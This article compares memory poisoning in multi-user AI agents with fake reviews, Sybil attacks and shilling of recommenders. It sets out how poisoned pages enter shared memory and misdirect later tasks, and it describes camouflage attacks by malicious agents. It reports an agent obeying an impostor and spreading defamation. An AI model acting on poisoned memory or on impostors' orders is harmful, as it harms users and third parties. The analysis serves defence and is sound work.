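# Memory Poisoning in Multi-User AI Agents and Its Parallels in Reputation Manipulation

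## How agent memory and reputation systems work

An AI agent is a language model plus the software that lets it act, for example by opening web pages, reading mail, editing files or preparing payments. It chooses its own steps towards a goal that a user sets. The model keeps nothing from one session to the next, so developers give agents *persistent memory*, which is information an agent stores in one session and can retrieve in later ones. *Shared memory* is persistent memory that the agent writes or reads on behalf of more than one user. In *memory poisoning*, an attacker influences what the agent stores, which can bias its later behaviour, including towards people the attacker has never dealt with.

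Online marketplaces have had a similar weakness for more than two decades. A *reputation system* combines many parties' reports into a score that others rely on, such as a seller's rating on eBay. A *recommender system* uses the behaviour of a user and others to predict what that user will want. Because both let strangers' reports influence decisions, some of those strangers have a reason to lie.

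### The memory cycle

Anthropic's *Using agent memory* documents a commercial system in which every session starts with a fresh context (the text the model can see while it works), and whatever the agent built up is lost when the session ends. To keep information for later sessions, the agent writes it to a memory store, a collection of text files that appears as a folder in its workspace. The next session attached to the same store can read the files.

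Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark for memory poisoning, reduce this cycle to two equations. Before session $t$ begins, the agent retrieves:

$$c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the user's request, $M_{t-1}$ is the state of the memory after the previous session, and $\rho$ is the search method. The result, $c_t$, is the retrieved text, which the software places beside the request before the model starts to reason. The agent then does the task. When it finishes, it writes:

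$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t)$$

The symbol $\tau_t$ is the full record of the session: the request, each action the agent took and its result, and the final response. The procedure $U$ updates the store, and $M_t$ is the memory that the agent will search in the next session. Memory starts empty, so $M_0 = \emptyset$.

When the agent opens a web page, the page becomes part of $\tau_t$, which is an input to $U$. An attacker who controls the page therefore controls part of what the agent may write to memory. The agent cannot retrieve this text through $\rho$ until session $t+1$ at the earliest.

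In the common design that *SMSR* (2026) describes, the retrieval operator $\rho$ converts the request into a list of numbers, arranged so that texts of similar meaning get similar numbers, and returns the $k$ stored entries whose numbers are closest to the request's. Because this search measures relevance and not truth, a false entry on the right subject scores as well as a correct one.

$U$ may only append a note, but many systems also perform *consolidation*, which rewrites, summarises or merges stored entries into new ones. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* that even an authorised summariser can turn a user's tentative claim into an apparent fact. They cite tests in which an agent's notes sometimes expressed a claim more confidently than the user had, and in which editing the notes made the agent rely less on the claim later.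 An entry can therefore gain credibility without any new evidence. A poisoned entry can also lead to further entries. Yang and colleagues note that when an agent retrieves one and acts on it, the new session record contains that action, and $U$ may store the record as another entry. Deleting the original does not remove the new entry.

### What agents store, and for whom

*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) borrows three categories from the study of human memory. Episodic memory holds past experiences, semantic memory holds facts, and procedural memory holds ways of doing things. For a purchasing agent, these might be a log of last month's order, a supplier's delivery time, and the steps for approving an invoice. All three can be stored together as plain text, but a false procedure can affect every task that uses it, while a false fact about one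 supplier matters only when that supplier comes up. The paper rates writing to procedural memory as significantly riskier than writing to the other two, because it can introduce bugs or let an agent subvert its designers' intentions. This warning is about procedures in the agent's code, but it seems to apply to written workflows too.

Agent memory also differs in who contributes to it. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes private memory, which belongs to one agent; organisational memory, which a team shares inside one trusted domain; and community memory, whose contributors have no common source of trust. Private memory in this sense can still be shared memory if the agent serves several people.

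Organisational memory can be shared widely, as it is in the agent announced in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026), which joins a company's Slack workspace and takes tasks from anyone in a channel. It keeps notes by channel, not by person, and according to Anthropic anyone in the channel can read and change them. The agent can also save workspace notes from any public channel, and it reads these in every channel, including private ones. *MemPoison* (2026) uses this product to illustrate how a message from any member, or from an account an attacker has taken over, can influence a shared assistant's later answers to everyone else. It would be hard to remove this risk and keep the benefit, because an attacker can use the same path by which colleagues teach the agent something useful. Designers can reduce the risk by restricting where agents can write. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for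 Claude Managed Agents* gives the example of an organisation-wide store that agents can only read, alongside per-user stores that they can also write to.

### From a web page to someone else's task

Suppose a manufacturer runs a purchasing assistant with one shared memory. A designer asks it to compare packaging suppliers. One of the pages it opens is controlled by an attacker and gives a false bank account for a real supplier, Holt Packaging.

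Nothing may go wrong in that session, since the comparison is about prices and the answer never includes the account number. At the end, $U$ condenses the session into a few notes, one of which gives Holt's payment details but may omit the address of the page they came from. Three weeks later, someone in accounts who has never seen the page asks the assistant to prepare payment of a Holt invoice. The note is about Holt and payment, so $\rho$ returns it, and the agent fills in the account number from what looks like the company's own records.

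*Indirect prompt injection* places instructions in a page, file or message that an agent reads while doing someone else's task. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues demonstrated it in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), on Bing Chat and on applications they had built. If the agent has no memory, the attack ends with the session. The page may distort a supplier comparison or trigger one bad action, but the attacker then has to wait for an agent to open the page again. Yang and colleagues give the example of an email that misrepresents a user's preferences so that the agent forwards invoices to an outsider. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, while one that stores the false preference might leak all the later ones too.

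Prompt injection and memory poisoning overlap but are not the same. An injected instruction can poison an agent's memory by telling it to remember something. But if the agent takes notes on its own initiative, the Holt page needs only a false statement, not an instruction. The delay between poisoning and harm also defeats some monitoring. Lin and colleagues observe that the poisoning is over before the harmful action begins, so a check on any single turn cannot cover both. An earlier version of Anthropic's memory documentation similarly warned that a successful injection could write malicious content into a store, and that later sessions would read it as trusted memory.

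The attack works only if the agent stores the poisoned content, retrieves it and acts on it. The *insertion rate* is the share of attempts in which the agent stores the content, and the *retrieval rate* is the share of later sessions in which it retrieves it. In an example with invented numbers, the assistant stores the false account 90% of the time, retrieves the stored note for half of later Holt payments, and uses a retrieved note 40% of the time. The chance that any particular later Holt payment is misdirected is then 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 18%.

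But the note stays in the store. If ten Holt invoices arrive, and their outcomes are independent once the note is stored, the chance of at least one bad payment is 0.9 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰), or about 80%. Yang and colleagues report both the share of runs with at least one success after the insertion and the share of later tasks affected. The imaginary attack scores about 80% on the first measure and 18% on the second, so an *attack success rate*, the share of trials in which the agent does what the attacker intended, means little unless the reader knows what counts as a trial.

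### How ratings and recommendations pool reports

*A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems* (Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru) divides a reputation system into a rule that turns feedback into a score, a calculation that carries out the rule, and a way to deliver the score to the people who need it. eBay's original rule was simple. After a sale, buyer and seller could each give the other +1, 0 or −1, and the site showed the running total beside each name. This let buyers who would never meet use one another's experience.

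Other sites show an average rating, which a single report affects less as honest reports accumulate. One malicious one-star rating lowers the average of a seller with 200 ratings from 4.6 stars to 4.58, but it lowers the average of a seller with only three five-star ratings to 4.0. Sites can further reduce the effect of one report by starting every newcomer near a neutral score and letting evidence move the score slowly.

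A reputation system shows everyone the same score for a seller. A recommender computes a separate prediction for each user. One simple method looks for people whose past ratings resemble the user's and averages their opinions of a new item, giving more weight to closer matches:

predicted rating = sum of (similarity × rating) ÷ sum of similarities

Say Ana has not read a book. Ben, whose tastes match hers with a similarity of 0.9, gave it 5 stars, and Carla, with a similarity of 0.3, gave it 1. Ana's predicted rating is (0.9 × 5 + 0.3 × 1) ÷ 1.2, which is 4.0. An attacker then creates an account, copies Ana's known tastes closely enough to reach a similarity of 0.9, and gives the book 1 star. The prediction falls to about 2.7. Adding fake user profiles or ratings to raise or lower an item's predicted rating is called *shilling*. The fake profile influences the prediction because its other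 ratings resemble Ana's. If the prediction used fifty genuine users instead of two, one fake profile would hardly change it, and the attacker would need many.

### Attacks that have a counterpart in memory

Most of the standard attacks on reputation systems suggest something an attacker could try on a shared memory.

| Attack | On a ratings site | Possible counterpart in shared memory |
|---|---|---|
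| Promotion | A seller inflates its own score | An entry presents one supplier as the company's preferred choice |
| Slander | A rival files false complaints | A false warning leads the agent to avoid or denounce someone |
| Sybil | One party votes through many accounts | Many accounts or pages repeat a claim until it looks confirmed |
| Camouflage | A seller trades honestly, then cheats | A trusted contributor helps with real tasks and plants false guidance |
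| Whitewashing | A seller with a bad record re-registers | A blocked contributor returns under a new name and writes again |

Promotion carries over most directly to agent memory, since a supplier who wants good reviews also wants agents to keep favorable notes. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports a case similar to slander. A researcher posed as an agent's owner, presented an invented emergency with defamatory claims about a named person, and told the agent to spread the word. The agent emailed its full mailing list and tried to publish a post on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The claims spread through messages rather than a memory store, but any recipient agent that keeps notes could have saved them.

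In a Sybil attack, one party controls many identities to gain disproportionate influence, which depends on identities being easy to create. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) notes that in an open network where an identity is just a cryptographic key, anyone can create identities at essentially no cost. Reputation scores for AI agents already suffer from this problem. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), a study of a blockchain-based scheme, found that among service-offering agents on Ethereum that also had other feedback, removing suspected Sybil feedback cut the median score by 15.9 points. A shared memory can also give one source too much influence, even without fake accounts. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) simulates many reports derived from one piece of evidence and finds large errors in confidence when a system counts the reports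 and ignores their common origin. Because the simulation builds in this dependence, it cannot show how often real agents make this error. Still, five employees' sessions could plausibly each produce a note about Holt's bank account after reading the same page.

In a camouflage attack, the attacker behaves honestly until trusted, then misbehaves. *MiniRep* (2026) describes this attack in teams that weight each agent by its track record. A capable malicious agent answers honestly until its weight is high, then submits a wrong answer. In *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface*, Ahn and Chang (2026) built a version that works through memory. Their malicious agent helps its team solve a task correctly while adding false guidance about a different, future question. Because the team succeeded, the system saves the whole record as useful experience. Here the agent helps and sabotages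 the team during the same task, and the system trusts the saved record, so the false guidance can take effect when the attacker is absent.

Whitewashing, or abandoning an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one, is the loosest match and rests on analogy alone. A cheating seller wants to escape a history, whereas a memory poisoner wants the entry to survive and only its authorship to disappear. If the store never recorded the author, the poisoner has nothing to hide.

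### Counted ratings and obeyed memories

The comparison has a serious limit because a reputation system usually counts reports, which bounds the weight of any single one. Chard and colleagues explicitly require this of their community rating service, Cairn, where one worst-possible rating of a previously unrated tool lowers its score only from 0.5 to 0.458. A language model does no such arithmetic on the entries in its memory and may follow a single one.

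*SMSR* describes this as a collapse of the line between data and instructions, because retrieved memories serve as examples that shape what the model does next. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes a poisoned entry that lies dormant until a user makes a matching request, such as sending an email. The agent then treats the entry as trusted and follows it. Lin and colleagues cite work in which a sufficiently prominent memory overrode the user's explicit instructions and determined which tools the agent called. Among humans, by contrast, Hoffman and colleagues judge that a lone slanderer typically has little effect.

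How an entry reaches the model also seems to matter a good deal. Ahn and Chang had a malicious agent push false guidance on its teammates as they answered questions about common misconceptions. Stating the guidance directly changed 18.1% of otherwise correct team answers to the attacker's chosen wrong answer. The figure was 79.5% when the guidance was in the team's memory and the attacker pointed to it there, even though no additional source supported it.

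This contrast has exceptions on both sides. Ratings are also vulnerable when there are few of them, as with the seller who has three reviews, and in high-value markets even a little negative feedback can do severe harm. For models, Ahn and Chang found much less influence on reasoning problems, plausibly because the agents could work out the right answer themselves, but an agent can't work out a supplier's bank account by reasoning. The number of entries matters somewhat during retrieval, although they aren't counted as votes. If the search returns three entries and the attacker has planted three close matches, the genuine record may never reach the model.

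Lessons from reputation systems about easily created identities and bought trust should apply fairly well to agent memory, but the protection those systems get from averaging does not carry over automatically. A designer who wants that protection has to build it in, for instance by requiring several independent people to confirm an entry before the model treats it as trusted.

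## Observed manipulation of ratings and recommendations

Fake reviews are hard to study because their writers try to make them look honest. Extreme wording doesn't reliably identify them, since people who loved or hated a product are often the most eager to review it. Economists have mostly used other evidence. Some compare websites where faking is easy with those where it is hard, some use a platform's own list of suspicious reviews, and some have joined the groups where sellers recruit reviewers. Each approach finds only part of the manipulation, so none of these studies gives a reliable total.

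### Hotels and restaurants with a reason to cheat

In 2011 anyone could review a hotel on TripAdvisor, while Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked a night there through its site in the previous six months. Faking a review was therefore much cheaper on TripAdvisor. *Promotional Reviews* (Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier, 2014) used this difference to study 2,931 hotels in the 25th to 75th largest US cities.

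The study took the share of each hotel's TripAdvisor reviews that gave one or two stars, subtracted the same share on Expedia, and tested whether this gap was wider for hotels whose neighbours had more to gain from posting fake bad reviews. Counting the extra bad reviews on TripAdvisor would not have been enough, because its users may have been harsher judges anyway. The gap was 1.9 percentage points wider for hotels with another hotel within half a kilometre. For a hotel next to an independent one with a small owner, it was 4.7 points wider than for an isolated hotel, or about six extra bad reviews out of 120. A similar comparison of five-star reviews suggested that independent hotels with small owners posted about seven more fake positive reviews than chain hotels with large owners.

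Small owners probably cheat more because they have less to lose. If a company that owns 41 hotels fakes a review of one, it helps only that hotel, but if it gets caught, all 41 may suffer. In a similar case in Ireland, TripAdvisor put a public warning on a hotel whose executive had solicited positive reviews, and it also removed reviews of other hotels in the group.

The evidence of sabotage is stronger than the evidence of self-promotion. The extra five-star reviews could simply mean that TripAdvisor's users like independent hotels more than Expedia's users do. A difference in taste explains the extra bad reviews much less well, since guests on one site would have to dislike a hotel because of who owns the hotel next door, which most guests don't know. The method detects only differences between hotels, so it would have found nothing if every hotel had faked the same number of reviews.

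Luca and Zervas (2016), in *Fake It Till You Make It*, studied restaurant reviews that Yelp's software had filtered out as suspicious, roughly 16% of the total. Restaurants with few reviews or recent bad ones had more suspicious positive reviews, chains had fewer, and restaurants facing more competition had more suspicious negative ones. These patterns could reflect how the filter works rather than how restaurants behave. Luca and Zervas partly addressed this problem with a second dataset, of businesses that Yelp had caught soliciting fake reviews in a sting, which supported their main results.

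### Inside the market for Amazon reviews

For *The Market for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021) had research assistants join private Facebook groups in which Amazon sellers offered a refund to anyone who bought a product and gave it five stars. Between October 2019 and June 2020, the team identified about 1,500 such products and tracked their ratings, search positions and sales ranks on Amazon. In a later count, there were about 23 groups on an average day, with around 16,000 members each, although many people probably belonged to several. The study identifies products whose sellers recruited reviewers, but not which individual reviews were fake, and it misses sellers who used more private channels.

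To avoid the obvious checks, the sellers gave reviewers search terms instead of a link, asked them to wait about ten days before posting, and encouraged long reviews with photos. Because the reviewers had bought the product, Amazon labelled their reviews as verified purchases. A purchase requirement like Expedia's therefore makes fake reviews more expensive but does not stop a seller who is willing to reimburse the reviewer.

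He and colleagues calculate what this costs. Suppose a product sells for $25 and costs $15 to make. The seller loses about $4.40 in sales tax, PayPal fees and Amazon's 8% commission, plus the $15 product, so the review costs about $19.40. An ordinary sale earns the seller $8, which means that the review pays for itself if it brings in 2.4 extra sales. In general, if $\lambda$ is the share of the price left after production costs, the number of extra sales needed is:

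$$Q = \frac{1.175 - \lambda}{\lambda - 0.08}$$

A better-made product that also sells for $25 but costs $20 to make needs 8.1 extra sales to break even on each fake review, because the review costs more and each real sale earns less. Fake reviews are therefore a better investment for cheaply made goods. This calculation leaves out the risk of punishment, which might change the decision for a seller with a valuable brand. Almost none of the sellers were well-known brands.

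The same comparison of costs and benefits helps explain why the team expected little sabotage on Amazon. To post a verified bad review of a rival's product, a seller has to pay the rival full price, and many other competitors would share the benefit. On TripAdvisor, a hotelier could post a bad review of a neighboring hotel for almost nothing, and the hotelier's own hotel was an obvious alternative for the same guests.

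Only 94 of the 1,500 products began recruiting fake reviewers in their first month on sale. When recruiting began, the 1,500 products averaged 4.4 stars, compared with 4.2 for competing products. This seems to differ from Yelp, where weak reputations were associated with more suspected fraud, though earlier, unobserved campaigns may have raised some of the Amazon ratings. Sellers also seem to have been reacting to a decline in sales in the weeks before recruiting began.

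After recruitment of paid reviewers began, the number of new reviews per week nearly doubled and average sales rose from about 16 to 20 units a week. The reviews may not have caused the increase in sales, because sellers also bought more advertising and cut prices at about the same time, and some of the extra buyers were the paid reviewers.

To isolate the effect, He and colleagues used Amazon's mass deletion of reviews in mid-March 2020. They compared 74 products whose sellers happened to start recruiting reviewers around that date, and so gained few lasting reviews, with 1,307 products whose sellers started at other times. The second group ended up with about 10% more reviews than the first and a sales rank about 31% lower, where a lower number means more sales. (The paper's text gives 45.5%, which is how much higher the first group's rank number was than the second's.) Since both groups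 had recruited reviewers, purchases by those reviewers should largely cancel out in the comparison.

This is good evidence that fake reviews increase sales, but the size of the increase is less certain. The unlucky group was small, and the deletion coincided with the start of the pandemic in the US, which changed demand for some products much more than others. The analysis adjusts for weekly shocks common to all products, but not for shocks that affected, for example, humidifiers and phone cases differently. However, the difference disappeared when the team assumed the deletion had happened four weeks earlier or later.

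### One early vote

Fake reviews may also influence what honest people write afterwards. This is hard to show by observation alone, because a comment with many early up-votes may simply be a good comment. In *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor assigned the first vote at random. Over five months, on a news site similar to Reddit, they gave some new comments one up-vote and others one down-vote, and left most of the 101,281 comments alone for comparison.

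The next person to see a comment with an artificial up-vote was 32% more likely to vote it up too, according to MIT News. These comments ended with an average rating 25% higher than untouched ones. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, describes this as path dependence, in which two equally good comments can finish with different scores because of a vote unrelated to their quality.

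A down-vote made further down-votes more likely, but it also prompted other readers to vote the comment up, and these up-votes outweighed the extra down-votes. MIT News quotes Aral's explanation that people are more sceptical of negative social influence and more likely to correct it. Muchnik and colleagues attribute the positive effect to both changed opinions and higher turnout, on a site where users already tended to vote up.

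Random assignment makes this the strongest causal evidence about ratings covered here, but it comes from one website. Duncan Watts, a social influence researcher, asked whether the asymmetry was specific to that site. The herding appeared in comments under politics, business, and culture and society, but not under economics, IT, "fun" or general news. The experiment also measured votes on comments, which are free to cast, so an early five-star review may not have the same effect on people spending money.

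### Attacks on live recommenders

Fake reviews written for human shoppers also enter the data used to train recommender systems. Shrestha, Spezzano and Pera (2018), in *Who is Really Affected by Fraudulent Reviews?*, measured the effect by training a common type of recommender on Amazon and Yelp ratings, with and without the ratings of suspected spammers. Predicted ratings moved by only 0.047 to 0.15 on average, while earlier simulations of shilling produced shifts of 0.5 to 1.5. But on the Yelp restaurant data, where a fifth of users were suspected spammers, 26.6% of genuine users got worse recommendations.

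The small average shift is little reassurance about deliberate attacks, because the reviewers in these datasets were presumably trying to impress readers, whereas a simulated attacker designs fake profiles to influence the algorithm. The labels were also rough. On Amazon, for instance, the team counted a user as a spammer for writing even one positive review that most voters found unhelpful.

Two groups of researchers went further and tried targeted attacks on working services. In *Take This Personally*, Xing and colleagues (2013) attacked the history that a service keeps about one user. When a user who is logged in to the service visits a page the attacker controls, the page makes the user's browser send requests to the service in the background, as if the user had searched for something or looked at an item. The service adds this activity to the user's history and uses it to personalise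 later results. The team promoted content it had chosen on YouTube, Amazon and Google's search engine.

Among the field studies of older systems, this one is the closest to memory poisoning. The victim's own software makes the entry, so the attacker needs neither a password nor direct access to the database. The service attributes the entry to the victim, and the effect appears in a later session. The purchasing assistant in the Holt Packaging example makes its false entry in much the same way, but its note reaches every user of the shared store, while the forged requests affect one person's history at a time.

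Yang, Gong and Cai (2017), in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, attacked associations between items. Many sites show what else a product's viewers looked at, based on how often the same visitors view both items. An attacker can repeatedly visit a popular item and then the item to be promoted until the site treats them as related. In an invented example, a camera's page lists ten related items, and the tenth shares 400 visitors with the camera. An attacker's tripod that shares 10 would need 391 fake joint visits to replace the tenth item.

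An attacker with a limited number of fake visits has to choose which pages to target. A very popular page reaches more people, but getting onto its recommendation list takes more visits. Yang, Gong and Cai formulated the choice of pages and the number of visits to each as an optimisation problem, and showed that the attack could work on YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn.

Neither study measures how often criminals or marketers use these methods, and the services have had years to change their defences. But both show that an attacker can bias recommendations without writing a review. Services that check reviews carefully may still accept browsing data with almost no checks, and an agent that takes notes on whatever it reads could have the same weakness.

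### Reputation scores for AI agents

A newer case involves ratings of AI agents. ERC-8004 is a public registry, launched in January 2026, that gives agents identities on several blockchains and lets others record feedback about them. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* covers all of the roughly 155,000 feedback records on three of those chains up to 13 May 2026. The registry's only rule against self-promotion is that an agent's registered owner or operator cannot rate it, and an owner can get around this by opening another account.

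A new account normally needs some of the blockchain's currency to pay transaction fees, so the study traced where each reviewer's first funds came from. If account A first funded B, and B first funded C, the study placed B and C in the same group. It treated reviewers with a shared source as suspected Sybils. This method flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base.

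Shared funding does not prove shared control, because somebody may pay the first fees for independent users. The reviewers' behaviour makes shared control more plausible. In the largest groups, linked accounts worked through long lists of agents and gave them similar scores with the same labels. One account on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times.

The study then recalculated the scores without the flagged feedback. Most affected agents on BNB Smart Chain and Base had no feedback left.

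| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of feedback flagged | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no feedback | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Affected agents that kept some feedback | 164 | 154 | 2,677 |
| Median change in their score after removal | −11.0 | +9.1 | +0.2 |

On Ethereum, the suspected Sybils had pushed scores up, especially for agents that offered a service. On BNB Smart Chain, removing them raised the median score by 9.1 points. Their low ratings there could have been slander or just an automated batch that was lower than other people's ratings, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

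Manipulation was also cheap. The registry accepts ratings of almost any size, and its basic summary is their average. Its most-rated agent had 1,552 records averaging 99.9, but a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero. Even if ratings were capped at 100, most agents had so few that a handful of new ones would be enough to shift their averages. An agent with four ratings averaging 80 reaches 90 after four perfect scores. The median agent needed only one new rating, which cost $0.055 on Ethereum and $0.0027 on Base.

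The registry's designers warn against averaging everyone's feedback and expect users to choose which reviewers to count, but the reputation services that would help users choose do not exist yet. The study provides evidence of widespread suspicious feedback but not of lost money, because it did not examine whether the scores influenced anyone's decisions.

At most 1.3% of the feedback on any chain came with evidence of a payment or a completed task, and the study recommends making such evidence compulsory. The Amazon market suggests that this would make manipulation more expensive but not end it. Amazon sellers who refund a reviewer lose the product and some fees, whereas someone who controls both the agent and the reviewer can pay themselves and lose only the transaction fee.

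### Late corrections

On Amazon, fake reviews raised ratings only briefly. The average of each week's new ratings rose from 4.3 stars to a peak of 4.5 and began to fall after about two weeks. After sellers stopped recruiting fake reviewers, sales declined too, and the share of one-star reviews rose. For products that had been on sale for less than 60 days when recruiting began, more than a fifth of new reviews two months after it ended gave one star. He et al. interpret this as a sign that the sellers were mostly promoting poor products, though some customers may have given one star to lower an inflated average.

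The products' position in Amazon's search results improved during the campaign and had barely worsened two months after it ended. The ranking apparently still benefited from the extra reviews and sales after both had faded. Similarly, notes derived from a poisoned memory entry can remain after the entry itself is gone.

Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews of these products, and it seems to have chosen them well. The deleted reviews were longer than the others and had more photos, and 98% were verified purchases, so Amazon was not fooled by the features that make a review look trustworthy. In the March 2020 deletion it removed many reviews by the same people, which suggests that it looked at reviewers' histories more than at individual texts. But half of the deleted reviews had been up for more than 53 days, while half of the recruiting campaigns lasted six days or less, so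 many sellers had finished recruiting before Amazon acted. Facebook regularly shut down the recruiting groups, but new ones soon replaced them.

### What could carry over to agent memory

In all three review studies, manipulation was concentrated among businesses that had something to gain and no large brand to protect. Sabotage appeared where it cost little and a particular competitor stood to lose. A company that wants AI assistants to recommend its products should have similar incentives. Its costs could be far lower than an Amazon seller's, because it doesn't have to refund reviewers to publish a web page that many agents read.

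Delay should matter at least as much. If an operator takes 53 days to find a poisoned entry, as Amazon typically did with the reviews it deleted, the agent may already have used the entry in dozens of tasks. In the Holt example, the attacker may want only one wrong payment.

These effect sizes should not carry over to AI agents. A tenth of a star on Amazon or an 11-point change on Ethereum reflects how those systems add up reports and, on Amazon, how shoppers respond to the total. An agent may follow one stored note completely or ignore it. The early-vote results depend even more on human psychology and cannot be used to estimate how much the first retrieved entry would influence a language model.

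Human readers seem to matter most for correcting errors. On the news site, people could undo an unfair down-vote because they saw the comment along with its score, and voting took one click. Someone in accounts who asks an assistant to pay Holt probably sees neither the note nor the page it came from. People discover the mistake when Holt complains that it has not been paid, and even then the complaint may go to someone who does not know that the assistant keeps notes.

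The asymmetry between praise and criticism might reverse in an agent's memory. On the news site, readers corrected false criticism and let false praise stand. False praise of a supplier in an agent's memory will often correct itself to some extent, as it did on Amazon, because the company buys from the supplier and finds out. A false warning makes the agent avoid the supplier, so the company never gets the experience that would prove the warning wrong. No field study has tested this reasoning, but it suggests that operators should occasionally recheck the warnings in a shared memory even when nobody has complained about them.

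## Controlled attacks on recommender systems

Researchers who simulate attacks know which reviews are fake because they add the fakes themselves, whereas field studies can only estimate this. They train a recommender on a public set of ratings, insert invented users, train it again and compare the two sets of recommendations. Many of these experiments use data from MovieLens, a film recommendation site that the research group GroupLens runs.

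### How a fake neighbour changes a prediction

The method that predicted Ana's rating of a book from those of similar readers is called neighbourhood-based *collaborative filtering*, and the similar readers are her neighbours. Some people rate everything generously, so a system of this kind usually considers how far each neighbour's rating is above or below that neighbour's own average. Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, attacked a recommender that used this formula:

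$$p_{u,i} = \bar{r}_u + \frac{\sum_v w_{u,v}\,(r_{v,i} - \bar{r}_v)}{\sum_v |w_{u,v}|}$$

Here $p_{u,i}$ is the predicted rating of item $i$ by user $u$, whose average rating is $\bar{r}_u$. Each neighbour $v$ has rated item $i$, and $w_{u,v}$ is the correlation between $u$'s and $v$'s ratings of the items they have both rated.

In the invented example below, Nora has not seen the target film.

| | Film A | Film B | Film C | Film D | Target | Similarity to Nora |
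|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | ? | |
| Omar | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.95 |
| Petra | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.89 |
| Fake user | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 1.00 |

Omar and Petra each average 2.8 stars, so both rated the target film 0.8 below their average. Nora averages 3.0, and without the fake user the system predicts she will give the film 2.2.

The attacker has never seen Nora's ratings, but the site publishes each film's average. Rounded, the averages for films A to D are 5, 4, 2 and 1, which happen to match her ratings. A fake user who copies these and gives the target a 5 has an average rating of 3.4, so its rating for the target is 1.6 above its average. One such account raises Nora's predicted rating for the target to 3.0, and three raise it to 3.7. If the system uses only the three nearest neighbours, three fakes replace Omar and Petra, and the prediction rises to 4.6.

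Lam and Riedl tested whether consulting more neighbours would make a recommender harder to manipulate by raising the limit from 20 to 500. The larger neighbourhood was slightly easier to manipulate overall. This is probably because only users who have rated a film can be neighbours for it, and half of the 22 films they attacked had fewer than 100 genuine ratings. For those films, raising the limit could add few genuine users.

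An item-based recommender compares films instead of people. To predict Nora's rating of the target film, it finds films with similar rating patterns and averages her ratings of them, weighted by similarity. If the target has a similarity of 0.8 to Film C, which Nora gave 2, and 0.2 to Film A, which she gave 5, her predicted rating is 2.6. If fake users who love both Film A and the target raise the similarity between those two films to 0.8, the prediction becomes 3.5. The attacker can change how much each of Nora's ratings counts but cannot add a rating to the average, so the prediction can never exceed her highest rating of a similar film.

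### What the attacker must know

The standard attacks differ in how they fill the rest of each fake profile.

| Attack | Ratings of items other than the target | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Random values around the site's overall average | That one average |
| Average | Values near each item's own average | The average of every item used |
| Bandwagon | Top marks for a few bestsellers, random values for other items | Which items are popular |
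| Segment | Top marks for one group's favourites, bottom marks for other items | What that group likes |

*Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems* (Mobasher, Burke and colleagues, 2005) compares the knowledge each attack requires with the effort of carrying it out. A random attack requires almost no knowledge, but its fake users have to rate every item, and it is still not very effective. An average attack requires the average rating of each item the fake users rate. Against user-based systems, it can work just as well when they rate only a small subset of items, so the attacker needs fewer averages. A bandwagon attack uses popular items, which the attacker can find on any bestseller list.

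These three attacks do little against item-based recommenders, so Mobasher and colleagues designed the segment attack to work against them. Its fake users give high ratings to both the target and a group's favourites, which makes those items look similar, and the lowest rating to other items, which makes the target look different from them. For instance, an author promoting a children's fantasy novel would pair it with the Harry Potter books. The author loses little by ignoring readers of gardening books, who probably wouldn't have bought the novel anyway.

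### Early results on MovieLens

Lam and Riedl used about a million ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 users. They added 25, 50 or 100 fake users, each of whom rated every film, and tried to promote or demote all 22 target films at once. The table shows the average rise in predicted rating, in stars, for the promotion attacks.

| Fake users | Random attack, user-based | Average attack, user-based | Random attack, item-based | Average attack, item-based |
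|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.50 | 1.03 | 0.03 | 0.36 |
| 50 | 0.67 | 1.19 | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 0.83 | 1.30 | 0.07 | 0.47 |

Twenty-five fake users, only 0.3% of the total, moved user-based predictions by a full star when the attacker knew the average ratings. The effect on recommendation lists was even larger. Lam and Riedl looked at the top 40 films because half of MovieLens users' searches ended by that point. An average user's top 40 contained 0.57 of the target films before the attack, and an average attack with 100 fake users raised that to about 11.5. In the item-based system, the number started at 0.24 and stayed below one in every promotion attempt.

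When Lam and Riedl added 100 random profiles that gave the target films the lowest rating, the item-based system recommended those films several times as often as before. They could not explain this increase.

Films with few ratings were the easiest to promote in the user-based system. When 100 fake users carried out an average attack, the number of ratings a film already had accounted for 87% of the variation in how much its appearances in top-40 lists increased. That figure comes from only 22 films, and the item-based system showed no such pattern. The pattern in the user-based system still matters commercially because new products have few ratings and are often the ones a seller most wants to promote.

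Lam and Riedl advised operators to prefer item-based systems. In *Evaluation of Profile Injection Attacks In Collaborative Recommender Systems* (2006), Williams, Bhaumik and colleagues tested that advice with the segment attack on a smaller MovieLens dataset of 943 users and 1,682 films. They targeted users who had given four or five stars to at least three of five well-known horror films, including *Psycho* and *Jaws*. About ten fake profiles, equal to 1% of users, raised the item-based predictions for this group by 0.6 stars, although the attack looked unremarkable when averaged over all users.

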